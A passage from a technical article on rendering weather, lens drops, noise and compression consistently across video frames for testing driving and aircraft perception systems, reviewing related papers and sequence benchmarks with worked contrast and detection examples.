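Z is the distance in metres, b is the fog density per metre, and t is the transmission, the fraction of an object's contrast that remains. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so b = −ln(0.05) / visibility, or about 3 / visibility. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette) classifies a visibility of 375 metres as moderate fog and 37.5 metres as dense fog.

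At a visibility of 100 metres, b is about 0.03. A car at 60 metres keeps 17% of its contrast, and one second later, if the gap closes at 15 m/s, it is at 45 metres and keeps 26%. In the next table, the last two columns show what happens if the software draws a new b between 0.02 and 0.04 for every frame:

| Distance | Steady fog (b = 0.03) | Thinnest draw (b = 0.02) | Thickest draw (b = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
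| 60 m | 17% | 30% | 9% |
| 45 m | 26% | 41% | 17% |
| 30 m | 41% | 55% | 30% |

The contrast of the car at 60 metres can now jump between 9% and 30% within a tenth of a second. In steady fog, a car would have those contrasts at 80 and 40 metres. If a network has learned to estimate distance from haze, its estimates may therefore jump back and forth, and the tester would wrongly blame the network.

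Smaller random changes matter less. In *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025) add fog to dashcam images from South Africa and vary its density by up to 5% for each image, so the contrast at 60 metres varies only between 15% and 18%. They mistakenly give b as 0.0375 for a visibility of 100 metres, but that value corresponds to 80 metres.

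Their method is designed for separate images, and its handling of distance would cause more trouble in a sequence than its random density. Because an ordinary dashcam doesn't measure depth, Mots'oehli and colleagues assume that it falls evenly from 160 metres at the top of the image to zero at the bottom. Suppose the horizon is halfway up an image 1,080 pixels high and the example camera is 1.5 metres above the road. The following values are for the point where a car ahead touches the road:

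| True distance | Assumed distance | Contrast with true distance | Contrast with assumed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 76 m | 17% | 10% |
| 30 m | 73 m | 41% | 11% |
| 15 m | 65 m | 64% | 14% |

The car should become clearer as it approaches through the fog, but in this sequence it is almost as faint at 15 metres as at 60. A tester looking at a single image would have little reason to suspect a problem.

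Measured or estimated depth solves that problem but can bring back flicker. If a network estimates each frame's depth separately and its estimate for the car varies between 54 and 66 metres, the car's contrast varies between 20% and 14%. The tester should therefore smooth each object's depth over time, after correcting for its movement relative to the camera.

Patches of fog also need positions in the world. Mots'oehli and colleagues create patches by laying a random pattern over the image. Keeping that pattern fixed through a clip would make the patches move with the car, like dirt on the lens, and redrawing it for each frame would make them flicker. Defining the pattern in map coordinates avoids both problems.

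The lidar data has to show the same fog as the camera images. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so as a first approximation the returning light falls to exp(−2bZ) of its clear-air strength, which is 3% at 60 metres and 7% at 45 metres. The fog also reflects some pulses, which produces false points close to the sensor. If a tester adds fog only to the camera images, a system that combines the two sensors can find the car from the lidar alone, which makes the test far too easy.

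The same law applies to flight over longer distances. In haze with a visibility of 5 km, an aircraft 2 km away keeps 30% of its contrast. Ten seconds later, if it is approaching at 100 metres per second, it keeps 55%. An aircraft on a collision course hardly moves or grows in the image at that range, so this gradual rise in contrast is one of the few changes in the image, and flickering haze would hide it.

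### Rain and snow in the air

At 30 frames per second, a raindrop falling at 6.5 m/s drops about 0.2 metres between frames, while a car at 20 m/s advances 0.7 metres. If the example camera's image is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a drop one metre ahead has about a one in nine chance of still being in view in the next frame. The closest drops therefore rarely appear twice, so the software can draw new ones in each frame, but it has to carry over the rain rate, the wind and the direction of the streaks from one frame to the next.

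This shortcut fails for drops farther away and at low speed. About 70% of drops 4 metres ahead are still in view in the next frame. When the car is stopped at a traffic light, even a drop 2 metres ahead stays in view for up to ten frames. A snowflake falling at 1 m/s takes about 65 frames to cross the same view. The software therefore has to track each particle from frame to frame in slow traffic, and for snow in general.

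The streaks' direction depends on the car's speed. Seen from the moving car, the drops fall and also rush towards the camera, so their streaks spread out from a single point above the centre of the image. For a car driving straight in still air, the height of that point is:

- height in pixels = focal length × falling speed / car speed

The point is 325 pixels above the centre at 20 m/s and 650 pixels above it at 10 m/s. When the car stops, the streaks become vertical. A tester can use this to check a clip in which the car brakes. If the streaks keep the same direction throughout, the software has ignored the car's speed.

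**Physical rendering.** Halder and colleagues add rain to an image from its depth, the camera's calibration and a chosen rain rate. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, extended the method. It works as follows:

1. Most drops are too small or too far away to fill a pixel, so the software renders them together as a veil. In rain of 50 mm per hour, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more.
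2. A particle simulator calculates the paths of all drops at least 1 mm wide, in the world and in the image. It takes the car's speed into account.
3. For each drop, the software picks a matching streak from a database of 20 computer-rendered streaks with ten patterns of oscillation each, then stretches it to fit the simulated path.
4. It estimates the light around the drop. A drop gathers light from 165 degrees, much more than the camera sees, so the software has to extrapolate from the image.
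5. It blurs streaks that are out of focus, blends them with the veiled image and restores the original average brightness.

The veil follows the same kind of law as fog:

- t = exp( −0.312 × R^0.67 × d )

R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour and d is the distance. The papers give no unit for d, but only kilometres produce plausible values. With d in kilometres, a car 60 metres away keeps 77% of its contrast in rain of 50 mm per hour and 52% in extreme rain of 200 mm per hour. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, it keeps only 17%.

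The car's speed is the important input when adding rain to a sequence. Tremblay and colleagues took it from satellite positioning for nuScenes and part of KITTI. For Cityscapes and the KITTI detection images, they drew a random speed for each image. This is reasonable for separate images, but in a clip it would make the rain streaks change direction in every frame.

The method doesn't hide rain streaks that fall behind objects, although the depth data needed to do so is available. The error is probably small, since Halder and colleagues calculated that 98.7% of the drops are within 4 metres of the camera at 50 mm of rain per hour. The method is also slow. At 100 mm per hour, one Cityscapes image took about 125 seconds on a single processor core, so a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second would take more than ten hours.

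**Realism in stills and in motion.** The physical method adds no wet roads, reflections or dark clouds. Tremblay and colleagues therefore also trained CycleGAN, a network that converts images from one style to another, on clear and rainy photographs. They then asked 67 people how realistic the rain looked in single images, on a scale that they converted to values from 0 to 1:

| Images | Realism |
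|---|---|
| Real photographs of rain | 0.77 |
| CycleGAN | 0.68 |
| CycleGAN plus physical rain | 0.52 |
| Physical rain | 0.44 |

The ranking is a poor guide for sequences. Tremblay and colleagues point out that their rain simulator is consistent over time, whereas CycleGAN doesn't guarantee smooth changes between frames. CycleGAN also added the reflection of a nonexistent pole to one image. A viewer may forgive this in a single image, but in a clip the reflection could come and go, and a detector might report it as an object.

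Training a detector on artificial rain gives some further evidence of how closely that rain matches real rain. One detector's score on real rainy images from nuScenes rose from 16.3% to 19.7% mAP after training on physics-based artificial rain. This gain can't show that the streaks are realistic, because the rainy nuScenes images have dark skies and blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. A tester who adds only streaks would therefore miss much of what rain did to the images in that dataset.

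**Rules for particles in three dimensions.** Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, in *Distracting Downpour*, describe a renderer that covers rain, snow, sparks and fog. It gives each particle a position p in space and a movement m of its own between two frames:

- place in the first image = P( p )
- place in the second image = P( T(p) + m )

P projects a point onto the image, and T converts the point's coordinates from the first camera position to the second. A nearby flake therefore moves farther across the image than a distant one, and all flakes shift correctly when the camera turns. m is zero for a patch of fog, so the patch stays between the same two objects when the camera moves.

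A particle should also disappear behind objects. The renderer compares its distance d with the distance D of the scene at the same pixel:

- visibility = 1 / ( 1 + exp( 250 × (d − D) ) )

The result is almost exactly 1 if the particle is in front and almost exactly 0 if it is behind. For motion blur, the renderer replaces each particle with several fainter copies along its path in space, so the camera's movement also affects the length and direction of the blur.

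Schmalfuss and colleagues render pairs of frames because they study optical flow. To fill a whole clip, a tester would have to keep moving the same particles from frame to frame and add new ones wherever the camera's view moves into new space. If the software generated new particles for every pair, each particle would last only two frames.

### Drops on the lens

Drops on glass can affect detection more than falling rain does. *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields for Robustness Verification* (von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, 2018) reports that falling rain affected the detection of objects and traffic signs only when it was extremely heavy. The paper therefore models drops that rest on the windscreen.

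The software models each drop as part of a sphere cut off by the flat glass. It builds a cloud of coloured 3D points from a pair of stereo images. For each pixel that a drop covers, it traces a ray from the camera into the drop, bends it at both surfaces according to the law of refraction, and gives the pixel the colour of the scene point closest to the ray. The drop therefore shows a small, distorted picture of the street. Finally, the software blurs the drop, because the camera focuses on the road and not on the glass.

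In one example, the windscreen is 30 cm from the camera and the drops have an average radius of 1.5 mm. In the example camera, such a drop is 10 pixels wide before blurring, as wide as the pedestrian at 60 metres. This fits the results that von Bernuth and colleagues got when they added drops to 450 KITTI images:

| Score | Without drops | With drops |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, all objects | 81.8% | 80.6% |
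| Cars | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Pedestrians | 55.2% | 51.2% |

These are single images, so they can't show how long a drop would hide the same person. To apply the model to a clip, a tester would keep each drop's position, size and shape the same and recompute the refraction for every frame. If the software copied the same rendered drop into every frame, the drop would keep showing the street as it looked at the start of the clip. Each image took about three minutes on the researchers' eight-thread processor, so a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second would take about 15 hours, though they expected a graphics processor to be far faster.

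Over longer clips, drops also have to change. New ones land, some merge and run down the glass, and the wiper removes most of them at regular intervals. A clip without a wiper stroke can still fairly test a camera that has no wiper. Each camera needs its own pattern of drops, because real rain doesn't cover the same pixels in every camera.

### Noise, blur and compression

Shot noise occurs because the number of photons reaching each pixel varies randomly. With an average of 100 photons, the number typically varies by 10, or 10%. With 10,000 photons, it varies by only 1%, so dark images are noisier. Shot noise changes randomly from frame to frame. Fixed-pattern noise comes from small differences between pixels and is the same in every frame.

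Shot noise changes from frame to frame and fixed-pattern noise does not, which matters for models that combine frames. When the camera and the scene are still, averaging four frames halves shot noise from 10% to 5% but leaves fixed-pattern noise unchanged. If a tester repeats the same shot noise in every frame, a multi-frame model loses this advantage and looks worse than it is. If the tester redraws the fixed pattern for each frame, averaging reduces that noise too, and the model looks better than it is. Testers also have to add noise after fog and darkness, because it depends on how much light is left.

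The length of motion blur is the speed in the image multiplied by the exposure time. At an exposure of 20 milliseconds, a lamp post moving at 50 pixels per second blurs by 1 pixel. When the car turns at 20 degrees per second, everything near the centre of the image moves at about 350 pixels per second and blurs by 7 pixels. Applying the same blur to every frame therefore adds blur when nothing moves and too little when the car turns quickly. A tester can compute the right length and direction for each pixel from optical flow, or from depth and ego-motion.

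Vibration smears each image during the exposure and shifts the whole image from one frame to the next. Adding only the smear leaves the bounding boxes in place, so the test omits the shift, which is harder for the tracker to handle.

Video encoders save space by storing some frames whole and describing others by how they differ from neighbouring frames. An error can therefore persist until the next whole frame. If there is one whole frame per second, the same blocky patch may remain around a pedestrian for most of that second. The tester should run the finished clip through the encoder that the vehicle uses, because compressing each frame as a separate image produces different errors, which don't carry over from one frame to the next. Compression also makes effects interact, because dense rain or noise changes so much between frames that the encoder has fewer bits left for the rest of the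 image.

### Weather from video-generation models

Schmalfuss and colleagues found that all earlier methods that were consistent over time and had correct 3D geometry used classical rendering. Models that generate whole videos have since become an alternative, and can add wet roads, reflections and changes in lighting without a 3D model of the scene.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models*, trained one model to remove weather from a video and another to add it. The second has separate strength settings for clouds, fog, falling rain, falling snow, puddles and lying snow, and it applies the same six values to every frame. This matches the rule of drawing conditions once per clip. The settings aren't physical quantities, so a tester can ask for stronger fog but not for a visibility of 100 metres, and has to measure the result.

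Real pairs of videos showing identical traffic in clear and bad weather don't exist, so Lin and colleagues trained on three substitutes: 20,800 pairs of videos from a game engine, about 1.1 million pairs of generated images, and 4,600 real videos of bad weather from which their first model had removed the weather. Only the game-engine videos have exact labels for the strength of the effects.

*AutoAWG* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on keeping the objects unchanged, so that testers can reuse the original labels. The model receives fine outlines of vehicles, pedestrians and signs, coarser outlines of everything else except the sky, and a depth map of the whole image. It fills in colours and textures for the chosen weather. During training, errors on the important objects count more. The model processes all cameras together as one large picture, which helps give them the same weather.

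The output needs a close look because the model generates videos in segments of 45 frames, and each new segment starts from only the last frame of the previous one. One frame shows where the snowflakes are but not how fast they are moving, so the snow could change speed where two segments meet.

Hu and colleagues had no videos of fog and snow for training, so they turned photographs from the ACDC dataset into clips by slowly zooming in to twice the size. The zoom resembles driving forwards, but the fog and snow don't change as they would on a real drive. A car that doubles in size has halved its distance, so in fog with a visibility of 100 metres its contrast should rise from 17% at 60 metres to 41% at 30 metres. In the zoomed photograph, it stays at 17%. Snowflakes also grow instead of falling. The model was trained on real driving videos in rain and at night too, so it may have learned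 correct motion for those conditions, but its fog and snow need a separate check.

Generated sequences should be checked for altered objects, because a generator can remove a pedestrian, change a van into a car or invent an object. If the labels stay the same, the test counts every such change as a detector error. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) shows examples of content that a model invented when adding weather to single images, and how the researchers corrected it.

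Hu and colleagues ran a 3D detector, BEVFusion, on original and generated nuScenes frames and compared the results with the original labels:

| Scenes | mAP, original frames | mAP, generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.355 | 0.338 |
| Rain | 0.344 | 0.293 |
| Night | 0.180 | 0.165 |

AutoAWG preserves objects much better than MagicDrive-V2, an earlier generator that reached only 0.182 on all scenes. The table has no rows for fog or snow, which nuScenes doesn't contain. A lower score is also ambiguous, because the generator may have damaged the objects or made them realistically hard to see. To separate the two, a tester can first regenerate a clip in its original weather, where any loss of accuracy must come from the generator.

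Other common checks are less useful for this purpose. Hu and colleagues used an image classifier to confirm that each frame showed the requested weather, but a frame with a missing pedestrian would also pass. They also reported FID and FVD, which measure how closely the statistics of generated images and videos match those of real ones. Both are averages over many clips, so one missing pedestrian hardly affects them.

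*Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) proposes checks for three kinds of fault: instability over time, violations of physics and unrealistic artefacts. One of the instability checks rates the exposure of a single key frame on a five-level scale from underexposed to overexposed. To find flicker, a tester has to apply this check to neighbouring frames and compare the levels.

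The tester still needs to compare each object in the generated images with the original recording. If the recording includes lidar, the tester can project its points onto the generated images and check whether each labelled car still covers the same pixels. A person should then watch the clips, paying most attention to small and distant pedestrians, because their outlines contain few pixels and give the model little guidance.

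The original lidar data can't replace lidar data recorded in bad weather, though, even if its labels still fit. *CrossLiDAR* (Nguyen, Walker and colleagues, 2026) generates sequences for several lidars, five frames at a time, and keeps them consistent with each other. The paper describes drift over long sequences as a weakness of earlier generators. Combining such a model with a camera generator might eventually produce matching weather for both kinds of sensor. Until then, the tester can add fog to the lidar data with the physical formula and match its density to the fog in the generated images.

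### Holding the settings of common tools

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is an open-source Python package for testing image models under degraded conditions. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a tutorial from the toolkit's developers, RichardWebster and Veenhuis apply haze and water drops to one drone image and measure how the detections change.

NRTK's haze effect takes a strength and an optional depth map. Without the map, it treats the image as a flat surface, so near and distant cars lose the same contrast and an approaching car never becomes clearer. For a clip, the tester should keep the strength constant and supply a new depth map for each frame. The map is easy to leave out. The tutorial's text describes one with the thickest fog at the horizon, but its printed code passes only the strength.

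To add water drops, the tester sets their number, their size range and a random seed. RichardWebster and Veenhuis found that the position of the drops matters as much as their number, and they recommend repeating the test with several seeds. In a sequence test, the seed should stay fixed throughout the clip and change only between repetitions of the whole clip.

The toolkit simulates camera jitter by blurring the image. According to NRTK's *Demonstrating Motion Jitter Perturbations*, a higher setting smears the image more and removes fine detail. The blur doesn't shift the image between frames, so the tester has to add that movement separately.

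Albumentations and imgaug are general Python libraries for altering training images. By default, both draw new random settings for each image, which adds useful variety in training. When they are applied to a clip frame by frame, the changing settings produce the flickering fog and jumping drops described above. To reuse the same settings across frames, Albumentations provides ReplayCompose, which records the settings used on one image and applies them to others, and imgaug provides the to_deterministic method.

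Repeating every random draw in each frame is right only for effects fixed to the camera. Repeated rain streaks stay at the same pixels, like scratches on the lens, and repeated shot noise turns into fixed-pattern noise. A repeated sun flare stays in the middle of the image while the car turns away from the sun. For rain, shot noise and flare, the tester has to separate the settings that should persist, such as the rain rate or the sun's direction, from the details the software should calculate or draw again for each frame.

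A tester can quickly check how a tool's effect changes over time by applying it to 100 identical plain grey frames and subtracting each result from the next. If the effect is dirt on the lens, the difference should be zero everywhere. Shot noise should make neighbouring frames differ across the whole image, but the average of all 100 should be almost plain grey.

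## What have tests on degraded sequences found?

Four recent benchmarks add weather, blur, noise and other effects to whole sequences instead of separate images. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tests algorithms that estimate motion and depth. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) supplies degraded clips from a camera in a car. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about a video. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) also tests these models, using a benchmark called PVRBench.

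| Benchmark | Degraded material | Effects | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustSpring | 2,000 rendered frames, each in 20 versions | 20, at one strength each | Change in estimated motion and depth |
| DRIVE-C | 10 driving clips, each in 60 versions | 12, at five strengths each | Estimated "sensor health" |
| GRAPE-Bench | 10,841 video samples, plus 572 videos of real bad conditions | 12, at one strength each | Multiple-choice answers |
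| PVRBench | More than 9,000 videos | 12, in four groups | Answers and the reasoning behind them |

None of the four scores object detection or tracking, so they provide only indirect evidence about the perception system of a car or aircraft.

### How the effects continue from frame to frame

RobustSpring starts from the test frames of Spring, a set of computer-rendered scenes seen by two virtual cameras side by side. Oei and colleagues made 16 of their 20 effects consistent in time, between the two cameras, in depth, or in several of these ways:

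| Effect | From frame to frame | Between the two cameras | Follows scene depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | Same settings | Same settings | No |
| Frost | Pattern continues | Different pattern on each lens | No |
| Rain, snow | Particles follow paths in 3D | Same particles, seen from two positions | Yes |
| Fog | Fixed visibility of 45 m | Same fog | Yes |
| Four kinds of noise | New for every image | New for every image | No |

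The true depth of the test frames is secret because it is part of the answers in the original Spring benchmark, so Oei and colleagues estimated it with an existing algorithm. On frames with known depth, the algorithm was clearly wrong for 5.6% of pixels. They also estimated the camera's path, but could only check by eye that the resulting rain and snow moved realistically.

The rain and snow in GRAPE-Bench also follow continuous paths, but the software uses an assumed, rough layout of the scene instead of reconstructing it. The fog drifts smoothly, and drops on the lens stay in place and distort each new frame, as real drops would. To simulate damaged video streams, He, Zhang and colleagues follow a 2021 benchmark of models that process video, and introduce errors into the encoded file instead of drawing blocks on the images.

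For PVRBench, He, Boo and Yoon describe each effect as a mask that changes smoothly over time:

- degraded frame = original frame × mask, with mask values between 0 and 1

They place obstructions according to depth, and every model receives the same masks. Taken literally, the fog formula can only darken a pixel. Real fog also brightens dark objects, so the formula can't fully describe how the fog was made.

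Most of this continuity between frames makes little difference to a vision-language model, because the model receives only a small share of the frames. In GRAPE-Bench, many models get two frames per second, and others get 32 frames spread over the whole video. A raindrop that crosses the view in a tenth of a second appears in one of these frames at most. The model would receive much the same input if the software drew new rain for every frame. Only effects that last for seconds, such as drops on the lens, look continuous at these sampling rates.

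### Driving clips without object labels

Aher recorded the DRIVE-C videos in Michigan on 1 and 5 April 2026 and took one clip from each of ten videos. Each clip has 128 frames at 30 frames per second and lasts about 4.3 seconds. Aher applied 12 effects at five strengths to each clip, which gives 600 degraded clips in addition to the 10 clean ones.

Aher describes the rain as streaks whose angle depends on motion, and the snow as particles of varying brightness, but doesn't say whether either varies with the depth of the scene or whether a streak in one frame continues in the next. Aher reports that settings such as rain density and streak angle are stored for each clip, which suggests that they stay the same throughout, but the software could still draw new streaks in every frame.

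Users of the dataset can check the added effect themselves by subtracting each clean clip from its degraded version. The two line up pixel by pixel, so only the effect and some compression errors remain. If the snow is continuous, the same flakes should reappear a little farther along in the next frame. If it follows depth, a parked van should hide the flakes behind it.

The dataset has no bounding boxes or lidar data, and each clip contains only one effect. All three night clips show towns under cloud. Applying 60 effects to a clip, one at a time, doesn't add new traffic, so any result is still based on ten scenes. A clip is barely long enough to show a pedestrian disappear behind a van and reappear, which can take 3.6 seconds at walking pace.

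The only model Aher tests on the clips estimates a "Global Sensor Health Index" between 0 and 1. The correct value is calculated from the type and strength of the effect, so it doesn't measure how much worse a detector performs. Across all 610 clips, the correlation between estimated and correct values was 0.34. It was 0.77 for underexposure but −0.16 for sensor noise, where the model tended to rate the noisier clips as slightly healthier. The model also gave one clean night clip a score of 0.15, below the average of 0.28 for degraded clips, so a car that relied on this estimate might report a faulty camera at night.

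### Scoring robustness separately from accuracy

A tester can still use unlabelled clips by comparing a system's output on the degraded version with its output on the clean one. RobustSpring does this for optical flow:

- R = the average, over all pixels, of the distance between the flow estimated from clean frames and the flow estimated from degraded frames

R is in pixels, and a lower value means a more robust algorithm. The formula doesn't use the correct flow. Suppose a lamp post moves 10 pixels. Algorithm A estimates 13 pixels in both clear weather and rain, so its R is 0. Algorithm B estimates 10 pixels in clear weather and 11 in rain, so its R is 1. Algorithm B is more accurate in both conditions but gets the worse robustness score. Oei and colleagues intend R to be read alongside the accuracy score from the original Spring benchmark.

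Rain and snow also make R harder to interpret because the particles move. If an algorithm correctly follows a snowflake, its flow differs from the flow it gave for the wall behind the snowflake, and R counts that difference as a loss of robustness. To measure this effect, the researchers excluded the pixels that the particles had changed. In rain, these were about 90% of the image, but excluding them changed R by at most 5%. In snow, they were about 60%, and R fell by up to 25%. Most of the score therefore comes from wrong flow in the surrounding background.

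Oei and colleagues tested nine optical-flow algorithms. These are the lowest, middle and highest values of R for some of the effects:

| Effect | Most robust algorithm | Median | Least robust algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 8.6 px | 20.0 px | 63.7 px |
| Frost | 7.0 px | 8.1 px | 8.4 px |
| Spatter on the lens | 5.7 px | 8.0 px | 9.3 px |
| Snow | 3.6 px | 7.9 px | 39.8 px |
| Impulse noise (random black and white pixels) | 2.4 px | 4.1 px | 7.4 px |
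| Fog | 0.8 px | 1.2 px | 16.8 px |
| Brightness | 0.2 px | 0.5 px | 2.7 px |

The strengths of the effects are only roughly comparable. The researchers adjusted each effect until the degraded images reached a set similarity to the originals, with a much lower similarity target for noise. In a small study, people usually agreed that the chosen strength looked reasonable, but the study covered only five of the 20 effects.

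The results for rain and snow dominate the overall averages. FlowNet2, one of the older algorithms, has the second-worst average of the nine, 7.0 pixels, because it fails badly in rain and snow. Its median over the 20 effects is 1.5 pixels, the third best, and it handles noise better than any other algorithm. SEA-RAFT has the best average and median, but its lead may be partly due to prior training on the scenes. Oei and colleagues write that they used no model tuned on Spring, yet the version of SEA-RAFT they list is called "Spring (M)".

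Noise caused larger errors than rain or snow in some stereo algorithms, which calculate depth from the shift of each point between the left and right images. For LEAStereo, trained on synthetic scenes, the four kinds of noise changed the estimated shift by 77 to 85 pixels on average, compared with about 20 pixels for rain or snow. A system that relies on stereo depth may therefore be at greater risk on a dark road, where camera images are noisier, than in a snowfall, although the noise in the benchmark is strong.

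The flow results also affect how testers should measure output consistency in bad weather, because mean temporal consistency (mTC) moves labels along the optical flow. If rain shifts the flow by 20 pixels, the labels land in the wrong places and a steady segmentation network gets a poor score. With artificial rain, testers can avoid this by calculating the flow on the clean frames and using it for the rainy ones. Recordings of real rain have no clean version, so their mTC values need much more caution.

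### Questions about degraded videos

GRAPE-Bench asks three multiple-choice questions about each video. The easiest might be whether the car stopped for a red light, and the hardest might require counting the vehicles in a queue. All 23 models tested on the artificial effects did worse than on the clean versions of the same videos, by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. These are the averages over the 23 models for eight of the twelve effects:

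| Effect | Videos | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, degraded | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty or obscured glass | Daily life | 80.8% | 60.6% | 20.1 |
| Defocus | Daily life | 81.6% | 67.5% | 14.1 |
| Drops on the lens | Daily life | 82.1% | 71.5% | 10.6 |
| Snow | Driving | 70.9% | 61.4% | 9.5 |
| Rain | Driving | 72.0% | 63.2% | 8.9 |
| Fog | Driving | 72.3% | 63.6% | 8.7 |
| Night | Driving | 72.1% | 65.7% | 6.4 |
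| Errors in the video stream | Daily life | 80.7% | 76.4% | 4.4 |

Accuracy usually fell most on the easiest questions. In snow, it fell by 13.9 points on the easiest questions and by 6.7 on the hardest. This may be partly because models often get the hardest questions wrong even on clean videos, so accuracy has less room to fall. But two other AI models rated the easiest questions as the most important for driving.

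PVRBench covers lighting, obstructions, camera motion and weather, and most of the models in the study are older. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered 51% of questions correctly on clean videos and 33% on degraded ones. Gemini-3-Pro fell from 62% to 55%. Every model in the comparison had its lowest accuracy with obstructions. In GRAPE-Bench, the glass effect, which also blocks part of the view, caused the largest loss. Neither benchmark made its effects equally strong, however, so heavier fog could have caused a larger loss than the obstructions did.

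He, Boo and Yoon also trained models to give the same answers for clean and degraded versions of a video. The training raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 33% to 47% on degraded videos and from 51% to 53% on clean ones. The degradation included shuffling the frames. Training a vehicle's perception system to give the same answers for shuffled frames would be a poor idea, because the order of the frames shows which way a pedestrian is walking.

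### Do the results carry over to real conditions?

Oei and colleagues checked their results against real images only for noise, not for rain or snow, which did the most damage. They compared each algorithm's accuracy on the noisiest 10% of frames from the KITTI driving dataset (20 frames) with its accuracy on the other frames. Algorithms that coped relatively well with noise in RobustSpring also did so on KITTI, except for FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected. This is encouraging, but the noise in the KITTI frames was probably far weaker than in RobustSpring. If the published estimates use the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the KITTI noise was about 2.4 to 3.5 levels, while the Gaussian noise in RobustSpring corresponds to about 29.

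GRAPE-Bench includes 572 driving videos recorded in real rain, snow, fog or darkness. On these, the ranking of models sometimes reverses. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than Cosmos-Reason2, a model of the same size, in all four artificial driving conditions and worse in all four real ones. He, Zhang and colleagues point out that the two sets of videos show different scenes and come with different questions. Their results for the clean versions help to show how much this matters. The table gives MiniCPM-V's lead over Cosmos-Reason2 in percentage points:

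| Condition | Clean versions | With the artificial effect | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +1.6 | +3.5 | −6.3 |
| Snow | +3.2 | +3.7 | −4.3 |
| Night | +1.1 | +2.2 | −5.0 |
| Fog | +1.5 | +0.5 | −12.0 |

MiniCPM-V was already ahead before anyone added rain or snow, and the artificial weather changed its lead by no more than two points, so most of the reversal probably comes from the different scenes and questions. The result is weak evidence that the artificial weather is unrealistic, though it is a good reason to test on real footage as well.

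Training on about 31,000 questions about artificially degraded videos also raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%. Some of this gain could come from practice with this type of question, and training a second model on the clean versions of the videos would show how much. With more intensive training, the model began to adapt too closely to the artificial effects. At the highest learning rate, extending the training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised accuracy on artificial effects from 85.7% to 87.4% but lowered it on real footage from 77.8% to 75.0%.

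### The same effect, redrawn or continuous

The four benchmarks don't show how much continuity matters for a test result, because none of them tested the same system with the same effect both continuous across frames and redrawn for each frame. Redrawing fog for every frame, for instance, can help one system and harm another.

Suppose a car stays 60 metres ahead in fog with a density of 0.03 per metre, so that it keeps 17% of its contrast. One detector needs a contrast of at least 20% to find it, and another needs 15%. In the redrawn version, the software picks a new density between 0.02 and 0.04 for each frame, with all values equally likely:

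| Detector needs | Frames with a detection, steady fog | Frames with a detection, redrawn fog |
|---|---|---|
| 20% contrast | 0% | 34% |
| 15% contrast | 100% | 58% |

With a tracker that starts a track after three detections in a row, at 10 frames per second, the system with the weaker detector would never find the car in steady fog. Redrawn fog would hide this serious weakness, because the fog occasionally thins for three frames, and the system would start a track after 3.7 seconds on average. With the better detector, the system would start a track after 0.3 seconds in steady fog. Redrawn fog would create a fault in this system, which would take about 1 second to start a track and might then lose it again.

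Models that combine frames add another complication. They should benefit from redrawn effects, because averaging weakens only what changes between frames. RobustSpring contains a hint that this benefit can't be taken for granted. It includes two algorithms for scene flow, which is motion in three dimensions. M-FUSE combines information from more frames than RAFT-3D does. These are their values of R for optical flow:

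| Effect | M-FUSE | RAFT-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, redrawn for every image (mean of four kinds) | 5.3 px | 5.4 px |
| Rain, continuous | 10.2 px | 27.9 px |
| Snow, continuous | 6.4 px | 19.1 px |

The extra frames gave no clear advantage with redrawn noise, while M-FUSE did far better in continuous rain and snow. But the two algorithms differ in other ways, and rain differs from noise in much more than continuity.

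A training experiment by He, Boo and Yoon comes closer to a direct comparison. They trained several models with masks that imitate real effects and continue across frames, using a different pair of effects for each model. They trained two other models with random masks. On degraded videos, the models trained with realistic masks reached accuracies of 50% to 55%, and those trained with random masks reached 43% to 47%. The masks also differed in shape and content, so continuity may have contributed little to the gap. The experiment varied the training data, but a tester needs to know the effect of varying the test data.

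Drops on the lens would allow a clean experiment. The tester prepares several patterns of drops and makes one copy of the clip for each pattern. In the continuous version, each copy keeps its pattern throughout. In the redrawn version, the pattern changes with every frame, arranged so that each frame still appears once with each pattern. With three patterns, A, B and C, the first three frames look like this:

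| Copy | Continuous version | Redrawn version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, B, B | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, C, C | C, A, B |

Both versions contain the same images in different combinations. A single-frame detector must therefore get the same recall and mAP on both, and different scores would mean the tester had made a mistake. Any difference in the longest gap, the time to first detection or the number of identity changes comes only from the order of the patterns. For a multi-frame model, recall may also differ, and the difference shows how much the model gains or loses when the drops jump between frames.

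The tester should run the experiment on many different scenes and compare the two versions scene by scene, because adding more patterns doesn't make up for a lack of varied traffic. The same method works for dirt and fixed-pattern noise. For fog, the patterns can be different densities. Falling rain is harder because the drops in a continuous version must move from frame to frame, so the two versions can't use the same images. For rain, the tester can only match the rain rate and the average visibility.

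The experiment would show how large the bias is but not whether the continuous version is realistic. To check its realism, a tester could mount two identical cameras side by side, spray water on the glass in front of one, drive, and then add artificial drops to the dry camera's recording. If the longest gaps and the number of lost tracks are similar in both recordings, the artificial effect is good enough for this purpose.

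## How much does a passed sequence test prove?

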